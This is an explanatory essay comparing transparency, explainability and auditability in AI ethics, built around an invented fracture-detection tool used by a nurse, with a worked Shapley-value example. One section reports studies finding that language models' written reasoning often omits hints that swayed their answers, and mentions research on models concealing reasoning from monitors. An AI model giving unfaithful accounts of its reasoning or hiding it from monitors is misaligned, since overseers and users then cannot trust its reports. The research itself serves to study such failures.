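# How Much Understanding of an AI System Its User Needs: Transparency, Explainability and Auditability Compared

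## What it means for an AI system to be understandable

In the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), a system is understandable to a person when that person can grasp what they need to know about it. Interest in the subject has grown with machine learning. In older software, a programmer writes the rules that turn an input into an output, and another programmer can read them. A machine-learning model contains many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts over thousands or millions of examples until the outputs are mostly right. The finished model can be accurate even when nobody, including its makers, can say in ordinary terms why it gave one output and not another. Doctors, recruiters, loan officers and civil servants now act on the outputs of such models.

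Most writers on AI ethics hold that AI systems ought to be understandable in some sense, but they disagree about who needs to understand what. Some hold that users need reasons for each output, others that users need to know what the system can and cannot do. Still others hold that independent examiners can understand the system on everyone's behalf, and some philosophers think that a proven record of right outputs is enough. The dispute is hard to follow because the parties use the same few terms, chiefly "transparency", "explainability" and "auditability", in different senses.

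### A nurse and a fracture tool

In an invented case that illustrates the disagreement, a nurse works at a minor-injuries clinic that has no radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images. A patient comes in with a swollen wrist after a fall. The nurse takes an X-ray, and a software tool processes it within seconds. The tool either draws a box round a suspected fracture, with a score for how likely the break is, or displays "no fracture detected". The nurse then either splints the wrist and refers the patient to a hospital, or sends the patient home with painkillers and advice. A missed fracture may heal badly, while a false alarm means an unnecessary journey for the patient and a wasted hospital appointment.

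The nurse is the user, the person who operates a system or acts on its output. The patient, who may never touch the system, is an affected person, someone the nurse uses the output to make decisions about. The nurse needs to decide within minutes, while the patient may want to know afterwards that software played a part and how to dispute the result.

Before acting, the nurse might want to know what in the image led to the box. If it was a faint line across the bone, the nurse can look for the line, but if it was a marker the X-ray technician left in the corner, the nurse should ignore the flag. Or the nurse might care more about knowing that the manufacturer trained the tool on adults, that it often misses small breaks in the hand, and that a second X-ray from another angle is a good check. Operational understanding is knowing what a system is for, where it fails and how to check it, without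 knowing how it works inside. A nurse with no time for either might settle for the assurance of a certifier, an institution that examines systems against recognised standards and vouches for them to people who cannot examine them.

This discussion concerns reliance, which means acting on a system's output, or letting the system act, without first verifying independently that it is right. Suppose a nurse uses an AI tool that checks X-rays for fractures. If the nurse sees nothing decisive in the image and sends the patient home because the tool found no fracture, the nurse has relied on the tool. If a radiologist reads the same X-ray before anyone treats the patient, and the nurse follows the radiologist, nobody has relied on the tool.

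Trust in a person involves more than this. A nurse who trusts a colleague's reading expects the colleague to care about getting it right, to admit doubt and to answer for a mistake. If the colleague barely looked, the colleague has wronged the nurse. A tool cannot wrong the nurse in this way, even when it fails, and much of what people call trust in a tool is trust in the firm that made it or the managers who bought it. In their report on medical AI, *Black box medicine and transparency*, Ordish, Brigden and Hall (2020) warn against pursuing trust for its own sake. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, they argue that the proper aim is trustworthiness, together with the evidence people need to give or refuse their trust intelligently. Similarly, a clinic benefits from nurses relying on a tool more often only if they rely on it in the right cases.

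Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong. Both describe the user's behavior, whereas reliability is the system's tendency to give right outputs in a stated range of circumstances. The range is part of the definition because a tool can be reliable on adult wrists and unreliable on children's. *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk-management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, uses an engineering standard's definition of reliability as an item's ability to perform as required for a given time and under given conditions.

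Suppose the fracture tool misreads five X-rays in every hundred. A nurse who always follows it will overrely on it five times. The overall error rate does not help the nurse avoid those five cases, because it does not identify them. The nurse would need more information, such as reasons for the tool's readings that the nurse can inspect, or a list of the conditions in which errors cluster. Yet if the nurse alone would misread ten in a hundred, always following the tool is still better than ignoring it. Defenders of computational reliabilism start from this last point. Their theory holds that people may justifiably believe a computer's output when a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can follow the inner steps.

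### Opacity and its sources

Whatever keeps the nurse from knowing how the tool works is usually called opacity. The most often cited definition comes from the philosophy of science. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque relative to a person X at a time t if X, at t, lacks knowledge of some epistemically relevant element of the process. An element is epistemically relevant, roughly, if it bears on whether the result deserves belief. Humphreys lets the details depend on the kind of process, and notes that even in a mathematical proof, one reader may count a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to matter.

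Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, in which a process is essentially opaque to someone if their own nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its relevant elements. He had computer simulations in mind, where the calculations are so fast and numerous that no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce them. The notion also applies to current AI. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) counts any system based on neural networks, the type of model behind today's chatbots and image tools, as opaque both in practice and in principle.

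Under this definition, opacity is relative to a person and a time, so calling the fracture tool opaque means little without saying to whom and when. An engineer at the manufacturer knows which hospitals supplied the training images, while the nurse does not but may after a day's course. The definition is also very demanding, since ignorance of a single relevant element is enough to make a tool opaque. By that measure the X-ray machine is probably opaque to the nurse too, who may have only a rough idea of how its detector turns radiation into a picture. Few people would conclude that the nurse should stop taking X-rays. Humphreys observes that philosophers have long argued over whether the user of a scientific instrument has to know what happens between input and output. Showing that a tool is opaque to someone is therefore not enough to show that they should not rely on it. One also has to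 say which of the missing elements matter to the decision they are making.

Later philosophers have loosened or disputed parts of this account. Beisbart, also writing on simulations, proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition makes opacity a matter of degree, so methods can be compared. It also focuses on understanding why outcomes arise rather than knowing every element, which is closer to what a nurse would ask. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to tracing opacity to a person's lack of skill or the limits of the human mind, and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from such limitations. If that is right, more knowledge or intelligence would not help the nurse in some cases.

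The sociologist Jenna Burrell offers a more practical division in *How the machine thinks* (2016), which deals with classification systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. Burrell separates three sources of opacity:

- deliberate secrecy on the part of a company or a state
- technical illiteracy, where the information is open but the reader lacks the skill to follow it
- the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale on which they operate, which can defeat skilled readers with full access

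The fracture tool might suffer from all of these at once. Its manufacturer treats the training data as a trade secret, the nurse has never studied statistics, and the model's millions of weights do not correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise as a sign of a fracture. Each problem calls for a different remedy. A law or a contract can end secrecy, and teaching or a plainer manual can make up for missing skill. Neither does much about the model's scale and complexity, so a clinic that obtains the full code to understand the tool will have addressed the secrecy but not the complexity.

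*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) offers a newer division that partly overlaps with Burrell's. It distinguishes "shallow" opacity, which comes from power structures, from "standard" opacity, which comes from the method of processing. It adds "deep" opacity, which concerns the informational content of a result and whether the result would survive new methods or additional data. Shallow opacity is close to Burrell's secrecy, but deep opacity has no obvious counterpart in Burrell's list. Even if the present model were fully transparent, the nurse could still worry that another method or another thousand X-rays might have led to a different verdict on the same wrist.

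### Competing readings of "understandable"

The opposite of opacity in AI has no agreed name. In 2019, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena surveyed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from companies, governments, professional bodies and charities. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of them. To reach that count, the researchers grouped eight terms as near-synonyms: transparency, explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and showing.

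Jobin and colleagues found less agreement on what the documents recommended. Some recommended that developers disclose source code, others the system's limitations, the use of data, the evidence for using AI at all, who bears responsibility, or how much money had been invested. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main groups proposing audits, while mostly the private sector proposed technical solutions. A regulator that wants access to a company's records and a company that sells explanation software can therefore both endorse transparency without agreeing on much.

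In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared six prominent statements containing 47 principles. They found that most of these fitted the four principles familiar from medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. They grouped the rest under a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?"). They want AI to be intelligible both to experts such as engineers and to non-experts such as patients. They argue that the other four principles depend on explicability. For instance, people cannot decide sensibly whether to hand a decision to a machine without knowing how the machine would act in their place.

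Understanding is thus only half of explicability, and a hospital can have the other half, accountability, without it. The hospital trust may have named a manager who answers for every error the fracture tool makes, even though nobody there knows how the tool works. Critics, including Robbins (2019) in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, dispute whether explicability should be a general requirement on AI.

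In *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asks those who develop or operate AI to tell people when they are dealing with it and to foster a general understanding of its capabilities and limitations. Where feasible and useful, they should also give plain information about the data, factors or logic behind an output, so that people harmed by the output can challenge it. Because the information is meant to serve this purpose, transparency does not generally extend to source code or private datasets, which may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome. The OECD also accepts that explainability can reduce accuracy, since it may require cutting the number of variables to what a person can understand.

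The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose guidelines are also from 2019, divides these concepts differently. Its requirement of transparency has three components, according to PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, a page of research guidance. Traceability means documenting the data, algorithms and decisions well enough that someone can later find out why an error occurred. Explainability covers both the technical process and the human decisions around it, such as why an organisation chose to use the system at all. Communication means that a system must not pass itself off as human and that its operators must make its capabilities and limits known. The group places auditability under a separate requirement, accountability, and describes it, according to PANELFIT's *Ethical principles*, as enabling the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes. Traceability connects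 the two requirements, because the same records serve both the person who wants an explanation and the auditor.

NIST uses transparency to mean that a person can learn what happened in the system, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the output means to the user. At the clinic, a log entry showing that the tool flagged the wrist at ten past two would belong to transparency, an account of how the model processes an image to explainability, and the statement that a score of 80 calls for a referral to interpretability. An earlier NIST draft, from October 2021, defined the terms differently. It tied transparency to whether an output is sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainability to whether people can easily understand a model's operations, and interpretability to whether they can use its output to make a meaningful decision.

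Academic authors disagree about which term is the broadest. In an influential 2018 paper, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton treated interpretability as the broadest term, covering both transparency and post hoc explanations. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) instead treats interpretability and explainability as components of transparency. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) reproduces Lipton's scheme with the wrong term at the top, and its authors had to add a correction after publication.

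The confusion has practical effects because the words appear in law. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions covering their characteristics, capabilities and limitations. A manufacturer could read "interpret the output" as requiring either reasons for each output or a good manual.

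Writers disagree substantively about whether transparency requires only that information be available or also that someone understand it. O'Neill, as Ordish and colleagues report, holds that transparency requires only disclosure, and that an organisation can disclose a great deal without communicating anything to anyone. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* defines transparency as covering only what people without a technical background can understand. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, treat transparency as a relation between a system and a role, such as job candidate, recruiter or auditor. Each role has legitimate questions that arise from its rights and duties, and a system is transparent to that role to the extent that its structure contains the answers. They set aside the question of whether the person in that role can understand the answers.

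This relational view fits the clinic well. A patient whose fracture went unnoticed can legitimately ask, "Why did you send me home?", and the answer involves the nurse's examination and the clinic's referral rules as well as the model. Brännström and colleagues make the same observation about a recruitment tool they assessed for a municipality. For this report's purpose, the view's weakness is that it covers whether an answer is available but not whether it is intelligible, and a nurse with a full waiting room needs both.

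### Transparency, explainability and auditability compared

Three separate capacities recur in these readings, though the terms for them overlap in usage. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes them clearly, and the definitions here stay close to that paper's. Transparency is the availability of honest, relevant information about a system, how it was made and its limits. Explainability is the capacity of a system, or of a method applied to it, to give a person intelligible reasons for the system's output. Auditability is the capacity of a system to be examined by independent parties against stated standards.

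A post hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate method, or the model itself, produces afterwards. One common type colours in the parts of an X-ray that most affected the tool's score. The faithfulness of an explanation is how accurately it describes what produced the output. An explanation can be easy to follow but not very faithful. Brännström and colleagues note that some post hoc methods produce explanations that satisfy the people who receive them but have no basis in the system's actual decision process.

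Auditability is a standing feature of a system and the organisation around it, whereas an audit is an event. Auditability depends on documentation, access to logs and the ability to trace data back to its origin. Verma and colleagues also distinguish internal audits by a company's own staff from external audits by outside parties. Companies seldom publish the results of internal audits, and outsiders tend not to regard these audits as independent.

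| | Transparency | Explainability | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question at issue** | What is this system, how did its makers build it, and where does it fail? | Why did it give this output? | Does it meet the standard? |
| **Who has to understand** | Whoever needs the information: buyer, user or affected person | The person who acts on the output or bears its consequences | The examiner; others need only know what the verdict covers |
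| **Before or after the output** | Mostly before | With the output or after it | Before release, at intervals during use, and after an incident |
| **What counts as evidence** | Documentation, instructions for use, test results, known limits | An intelligible account that is faithful to the real process | Records, logs, access to the model, the examiner's own tests |
| **Typical failure** | Information that nobody can use, or that omits what matters | A convincing account that does not match what happened | An examiner without access or independence, or a standard that misses the fault |
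| **At the clinic** | A leaflet stating that the manufacturer tested the tool on adults only | A highlighted line across the bone | An inspector's report on missed fractures at several hospitals |

Timing affects how each can help the nurse. A leaflet can change how the nurse treats every child who comes in, but it has no information about the wrist now on the screen. A highlighted line applies only to that wrist. An inspector's report may have settled months earlier whether the clinic should buy the tool.

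### Each one without the others

A system can have any one of these capacities and lack the rest. Suppose the manufacturer of the fracture tool publishes the model's weights, as the developers of many large AI models now do. This is extensive transparency in O'Neill's sense of disclosure, and anyone can download the file, which contains tens of millions of numbers. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose scheme Brännström and colleagues summarise, distinguishes between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, knowing how code realises it, and knowing what happened in a particular run. With the weights and the code, an engineer can rerun the patient's X-ray and record every intermediate value, and still not know how the model as a whole distinguishes a fracture from a shadow. The nurse is no better off. An auditor can now test the model directly, but can't learn from the weights where the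 training images came from or what happened when clinics used the tool. The example also suggests why the definition of transparency needs the word "relevant", since one sentence about children's wrists would help the nurse more than the entire file.

The reverse can happen if the nurse uploads the X-ray to a general-purpose chatbot and asks whether the wrist has a fracture and why. The chatbot says yes, because a thin dark line crosses the radius, one of the two forearm bones, just above the joint. The nurse understands the explanation and can look for the line. But the clinic keeps no copy of the exchange, the company behind the chatbot has published nothing about how well it reads X-rays, and a new version may have replaced it by next month. If the patient complains, nobody can reconstruct what happened. The explanation may also be unfaithful, because the line could be there but have played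 no part in producing the answer. In that case, the nurse has a useful hint about the bone but is wrong about how the chatbot reached its answer. A system that only gave unfaithful explanations would only appear explainable.

Finally, suppose the manufacturer publishes nothing and the tool shows only the box, without reasons. Inspectors have signed a confidentiality agreement, examined the training records and run the tool on several thousand X-rays for which they know the right answer. The tool is auditable, though it remains closed to everyone at the clinic. European law allows such an arrangement. Under the AI Act, as Verma and colleagues describe it, member states appoint organisations called notified bodies, which assess certain high-risk systems by checking their technical documentation and the procedures behind them. The Expert Group likewise said that independently auditing a system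 does not require its owner to publish intellectual property.

The separation has limits, which are clearest in this last case. The inspectors could do their work only because the manufacturer was transparent to them, if to nobody else. Verma and colleagues' definition of auditability does not require a system to be explainable, but they list the lack of explainability in complex models among the main technical barriers to auditing. Inspectors who cannot find out why the tool fails can still count how often it failed on the X-rays they had, but they have less basis for predicting whether it will fail more often next year, when the clinic buys a new X-ray machine.

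## The view that users need reasons for outputs: explainability

An inspector's report may show that the fracture tool works well at other hospitals, but not why it drew a box on this patient's wrist. People who want AI to be explainable consider that reason the most important information. They hold that anyone who acts on an output with serious consequences should be able to learn which considerations produced it. Many published principles express a similar view, and Robbins, who opposes a general requirement for explainability, collects several. The Public Voice, a non-governmental organisation, wants people to have access to the factors and logic behind any AI decision that concerns them, and Google has promised "relevant explanations" for its systems.

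An explanation in this sense is more specific than an account of how the system works. In 2015, Google's photo software labelled two young Black people as gorillas. Robbins points out that nobody would have accepted the reply that the picture's features correlated with those of training images labelled "gorilla". A reply of that form would fit every label the software produced, and people wanted to know what in this picture had led to this label. A good track record does not explain a particular decision either. If the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient and a nurse asks why, saying that the best surgeon made the decision does not explain it.

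### Four arguments for giving reasons

The most practical argument concerns errors:

1. A system that is usually right is still sometimes wrong, and its overall accuracy does not identify the wrong cases.
2. Many wrong outputs rest on considerations that a competent person would recognise as bad.
3. Someone who can see the considerations can catch some of these outputs before they do harm.
4. So where errors are serious, the people who act on outputs should receive the reasons for them.

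A well-known medical case supports the second and third premises. Researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below average. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the treatment that kept them alive. Caruana and colleagues, who revisited the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), report that the researchers then decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might contain other such patterns that nobody could see.

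Researchers caught this error before any hospital used the model. The argument therefore supports giving reasons to people who can recognise a bad one. At the clinic, that includes the nurse, who knows that a marker in the corner of an X-ray has nothing to do with the bone. Giving the nurse reasons protects the patient only indirectly. The argument also depends on whether explanations help people catch more errors, and the experimental evidence on this is mixed.

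A second line of argument starts from responsibility. Robbins considers it the real basis of the demand for explicability, and links it to "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons:

1. Only people can bear moral responsibility for a decision.
2. To bear it, a person must be able to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the system's output.
3. Nobody can do this sensibly without knowing the considerations behind the output.
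4. So the person who acts on the output needs to know those considerations.

In one of Robbins's examples, a police officer tells a judge that an offender is dangerous. If the officer's reason is that the offender made threats in custody, the judge may accept the label, but if the reason is dark skin, the judge should reject it. A judge who receives the same label from an algorithm also needs to know the reason for it, even if the label is correct. In another example, a chess player makes an excellent move because it makes the board look balanced. The move is justified, but nobody should take the player's advice on the next move, because the player's reason has nothing to do with winning.

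The argument supports explanations suited to the user, since a coloured map of the regions in a brain scan that led to a diagnosis may help a physician but mean nothing to the patient. The argument's weak point is its third premise, because people can sometimes control a technology without knowing the reasons behind each result. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, defends explicability but accepts that nobody needs to know how a pill works if tests have shown it to be safe and effective and people know when to take it. A nurse with operational understanding of the fracture tool, who knows that it often misses small breaks in the hand, can overrule it on a swollen hand without an explanation of that particular output.

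The argument from autonomy concerns the patient. Its model is informed consent in medicine:

1. Competent adults are entitled to make their own decisions about their bodies and lives.
2. To do so they must understand their situation and how others have assessed it.
3. Where an AI output forms part of the assessment, this includes the reasons for the output.
4. So the affected person should receive those reasons, usually from the user.

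The third premise again claims more than the others support. A patient deciding whether to go home or insist on a hospital visit needs to know that software helped rule out a fracture, how often it misses one, and what the nurse found on examining the wrist. An explanation of which parts of the image affected the score would provide only a small part of what the patient needs, and few patients could interpret it.

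Contestation provides a stronger case for the affected person. In 2009 the city of Washington introduced a complex, proprietary model to evaluate its schoolteachers and dismissed some of them partly on the basis of its scores. The teachers could find nobody to explain why. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to argue that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers, to plan around the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account. In outline:

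1. An institution that people cannot avoid, and that has serious power over their prospects, is legitimate and fair only if they can get its mistakes and abuses corrected.
2. People who are not experts can seldom recognise a mistake or abuse from the result alone.
3. An explanation of the rules, and of why the rules are appropriate, enables them to do so at a tolerable cost to the institution.
4. So the people affected have a right to such an explanation.

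The argument depends heavily on the second premise, because one might think that evidence of unfairness is enough. Vredenburgh answers with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected each time. A friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family who could notice this. Someone who learns that they were rejected because of a credit score would probably not know that the employer was using it as a proxy for trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful proxy.

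The right that Vredenburgh defends covers the main rules by which inputs lead to results and the reasons for those rules, but seldom the full history of a particular decision. For example, an Australian government system for detecting welfare fraud assumed that claimants earned their yearly income evenly across the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal or insecure work. Anyone who knew the general method could see the fault. This information overlaps with what transparency provides, and a good public description of a system might supply most of it.

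Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. Others, such as Seth Lazar, extend the demand for explanation from individuals to the public. MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy* summarises his argument that the public must be able to know about and challenge how others govern it, and that opaque systems may make this impossible.

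Cheon argues that writers on explicability are wrong to look for a single purpose and audience. In his view, users need explanations to make informed decisions of their own, and affected people need them for their trust to be warranted. Trust is warranted when the trusted party is competent and responds to the fact that others depend on it. A tool cannot respond in this way, but the people who develop, operate and inspect it can. Cheon thinks they cannot show that a decision was fair while the algorithm remains opaque. That last claim is open to doubt, since an inspector can compare a tool's error rates for different groups of patients without knowing the reasons for its outputs.

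### A model simple enough to read

All of these arguments require that someone can produce the reasons for an output. How far that is possible depends on the method. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes global methods, which aim to explain a model as a whole, from local methods, which explain one or a few outputs. Developers can also either keep a model simple from the start or add post hoc explanations to a complex one.

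The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a complex model can never be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. Rudin also disputes the common belief that simpler models are less accurate. When the data are a table of meaningful items, such as age or income, simple models often perform as well as complex ones. One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts whether an offender will be arrested again from a few rules about age, sex and previous offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that courts in the United States have used.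 Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable model performs equally well.

A readable model shows its user the actual rule that produced the output, so the user need not ask whether the explanation is faithful. But Mittelstadt notes that a person can take in a whole model only if it has few features and interactions. The fracture tool works from pixels, and no short list of rules about pixels describes a broken bone. Researchers, including Rudin's group, have built image models that compare parts of a new picture with stored examples. A fracture tool of this type could show the nurse a break from its training data that it matched with the line in the image of the patient's wrist. The nurse would know which comparison the tool had made, but not why the two images counted as similar.

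If the original model is too complex to read, developers can train a simpler one to imitate it. Mittelstadt observes that researchers often call this imitation an explanation, although it is better thought of as a tool for deriving explanatory statements. Developers have to trade off the imitation's simplicity, how much it reveals, and the range of cases it covers. A single rule might describe the fracture tool's behaviour well on adult wrists but be useless for ankles.

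### Feature scores and counterfactuals for one wrist

Feature scores are a common local method. They divide an output among the parts of the input according to how much each part contributed. Suppose the fracture tool gives the patient's wrist a score of 0.80, and draws a box whenever the score is at least 0.60. The X-ray has two notable features, a dark line across the bone and a letter that the technician placed in the corner. An engineer covers up one or both and runs the tool again:

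| Features left visible | Fracture score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Letter only | 0.30 |
| Line only | 0.50 |
| Line and letter | 0.80 |

Removing the line from the complete image lowers the score by 0.50, and removing the letter lowers it by 0.30. Together these make 0.80, although the two features raised the score by only 0.70, from 0.10 to 0.80. The discrepancy arises because the features have more effect together than apart, and this way of counting credits the extra effect to both of them. The Shapley value, which comes from a method in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, avoids the problem. It averages each feature's contribution over every order in which someone could add the features:

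- line: ½ × (0.50 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.45
- letter: ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.25

These do add up to 0.70. The nurse learns that the line contributed most but that the letter, which should not have counted, contributed more than a third.

The engineer needs four runs for two features but more than a million (2²⁰) for twenty, so practical methods estimate the scores from a sample of combinations. The scores also depend on what the engineer puts in place of a covered feature, so a grey patch, a blurred patch and a patch of healthy bone can produce different scores for the same X-ray. The scores do not show whether a feature should have influenced the output. The nurse can see at once that the letter is irrelevant, but would not know how to interpret a high score for an unremarkable patch of bone.

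A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. The usual example is a bank telling a rejected loan applicant that it would have accepted the application had their income been £3,000 higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this type of explanation in 2017 as a way to inform people about automated decisions without revealing how the model works internally. Given a model f and an input x, the method looks for the closest input x′, under a chosen measure of distance, for which f(x′) gives the other result.

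For the wrist, the table contains two counterfactuals. Without the letter, the score would have been 0.50, below the threshold of 0.60, and the tool would have displayed "no fracture detected". Without the line, the score would have been 0.30, with the same result. Both statements are true of the tool, but a nurse who saw only the one about the line would probably trust the box, while the one about the letter would be a reason to doubt it. A manufacturer that reports only one counterfactual can therefore strongly influence how reasonable its tool appears.

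Counterfactual explanations are more useful to a loan applicant than to a patient, because the applicant may be able to earn more, while the patient cannot change what the X-ray shows. Even for the applicant, a counterfactual that is true of the model may be poor advice. Vredenburgh distinguishes what would have changed the model's output from what tends to bring about the outcome the institution cares about. A borrower who learns only how to raise the score may do so without becoming more able to repay the loan.

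### A language model's account of its own reasoning

The nurse can get an explanation more simply from the chatbot that reads X-rays, by asking it for one. Many current models also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and readers naturally take these steps to be the reasons for the answer. But the model generates them the same way as any other text, and they can leave out something that affected the answer.

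Researchers do not know the model's true reasons, so they cannot compare the written steps with them. Instead, they can ask the model a question, then repeat it with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written steps mention the hint. At the clinic, a nurse might repeat a question and add that a colleague suspects a fracture. The chatbot might then change its answer from no to yes, but mention only a dark line in its explanation, not the colleague's suspicion.

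Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran a test of this kind, with six types of hint, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues used no hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of opposite comparison questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, persistently gave the same answer to both questions, with a plausible argument each time, in 13% of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 0.04% of pairs when it reasoned at length.

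The same Claude model thus did poorly on one test and almost perfectly on the other. The tests measure different things. One covers only cases where an improper influence was present, while the other looks for contradictions across ordinary questions, where such influences may be rare. A model therefore has no single rate of faithfulness. The type of task also matters. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues found that models have more difficulty concealing their reasoning when the problem is too hard to solve without writing out the steps. Newer models have replaced all the models in these experiments, so the percentages should not be taken as current rates.

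The hint experiments are more worrying for the nurse. An explanation is most useful when something irrelevant has influenced the answer, and in those cases the models usually did not mention that influence.

### Whether a partly false explanation can give understanding

Most of these methods explain a complex model by simplifying it, so their explanations are partly false. Critics call such explanations rationalisations, like the respectable motives people sometimes invent for what they have already done.

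Some philosophers reply that understanding does not require complete truth. Andrés Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), argues that the purpose of an explanation is to make a model or decision understandable to the people concerned. Many machine-learning models cannot be given a strictly true explanation, so Páez relaxes that requirement and asks which simplified account best fits the audience and the purpose. The goal is "objectual" understanding, a grasp of a whole subject, such as a city's transport system. Páez thinks simpler models that approximate the original are the best way to achieve it.

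Will Fleisher argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) that a simplified model of an AI system can give genuine understanding, even though it works quite differently from the system it represents. Fleisher compares such models to the idealised models that scientists regularly use despite knowing them to be false. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it helps people understand why the pressure in a sealed container rises with temperature.

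The comparison is persuasive for understanding a tool in general. Suppose that on 95 wrists in 100, the tool's behaviour matches a simple rule: it draws a box when a dark line reaches the edge of the bone. A nurse who learns the rule knows something valuable. But physicists also know when the gas law fails, such as at very high pressure, while the nurse does not know whether the present wrist is one of the 95. To decide about a single patient, the nurse also needs to know when the rule fails. Vredenburgh similarly holds that false explanations are useless or harmful to people who act on them, but that approximately true rules can be good enough, as they are for explaining the decisions of large organisations.

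Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, draw a different conclusion from the charge of rationalisation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which moved an agent to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. An effective explanation needs motivating reasons, which they think post hoc methods cannot provide. A justification needs only normative reasons, so people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

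This fits many cases at the clinic. If the box leads the nurse to notice a clear break, the break is a good reason to splint the wrist, whatever caused the tool to draw the box. But the nurse has then confirmed the fracture independently and is no longer relying on the tool. The case is harder when the nurse sees nothing decisive and has only the tool to go on. The image then gives the nurse no normative reason to act, and a justification would have to come from elsewhere, such as the tool's record on similar X-rays.

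### Robbins's objection and the replies

Robbins objects to the principle that AI must be explicable, though he does not deny that explanations can be useful. He thinks the need for an explanation depends on the action, not on who or what performs it. When his daughter hits her brother, he demands an explanation, but when she suddenly starts to dance, "I don't know" is a perfectly good answer. It would be absurd to conclude that children must be explicable. Some actions call for an explanation because they harm someone. Likewise, a refused loan calls for one whether a clerk or a computer made the decision.

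A general principle would also rule out useful systems. Robbins describes an algorithm that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected them with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds sooner. He argues that it can do no harm, because if it misses a case, the operator is no worse off than without it. In a footnote he acknowledges that operators may stop listening for the signs themselves and assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the algorithm reports one. Likewise, the fracture tool's "No fracture detected" does harm if it stops a nurse from ordering a second X-ray they would otherwise have ordered.

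Robbins argues that explainability faces a dilemma, which he compares to the one in Joseph Heller's *Catch-22*. An explanation helps a person to control a decision only if the person knows which considerations are acceptable. A bank employee can reject "the applicant is short" as a reason for refusing a loan, and accept "the applicant has high debts", only if the employee already knows that debts matter and height does not. But in that case, Robbins argues, the bank could program the acceptable considerations directly and do without machine learning. If nobody knows which considerations are acceptable, the explanation cannot justify the decision, though it may suggest a hypothesis, such as a link between a certain eye colour and a disease, which researchers can test and then program. He concludes that decisions that require explanations should not be left to machine learning.

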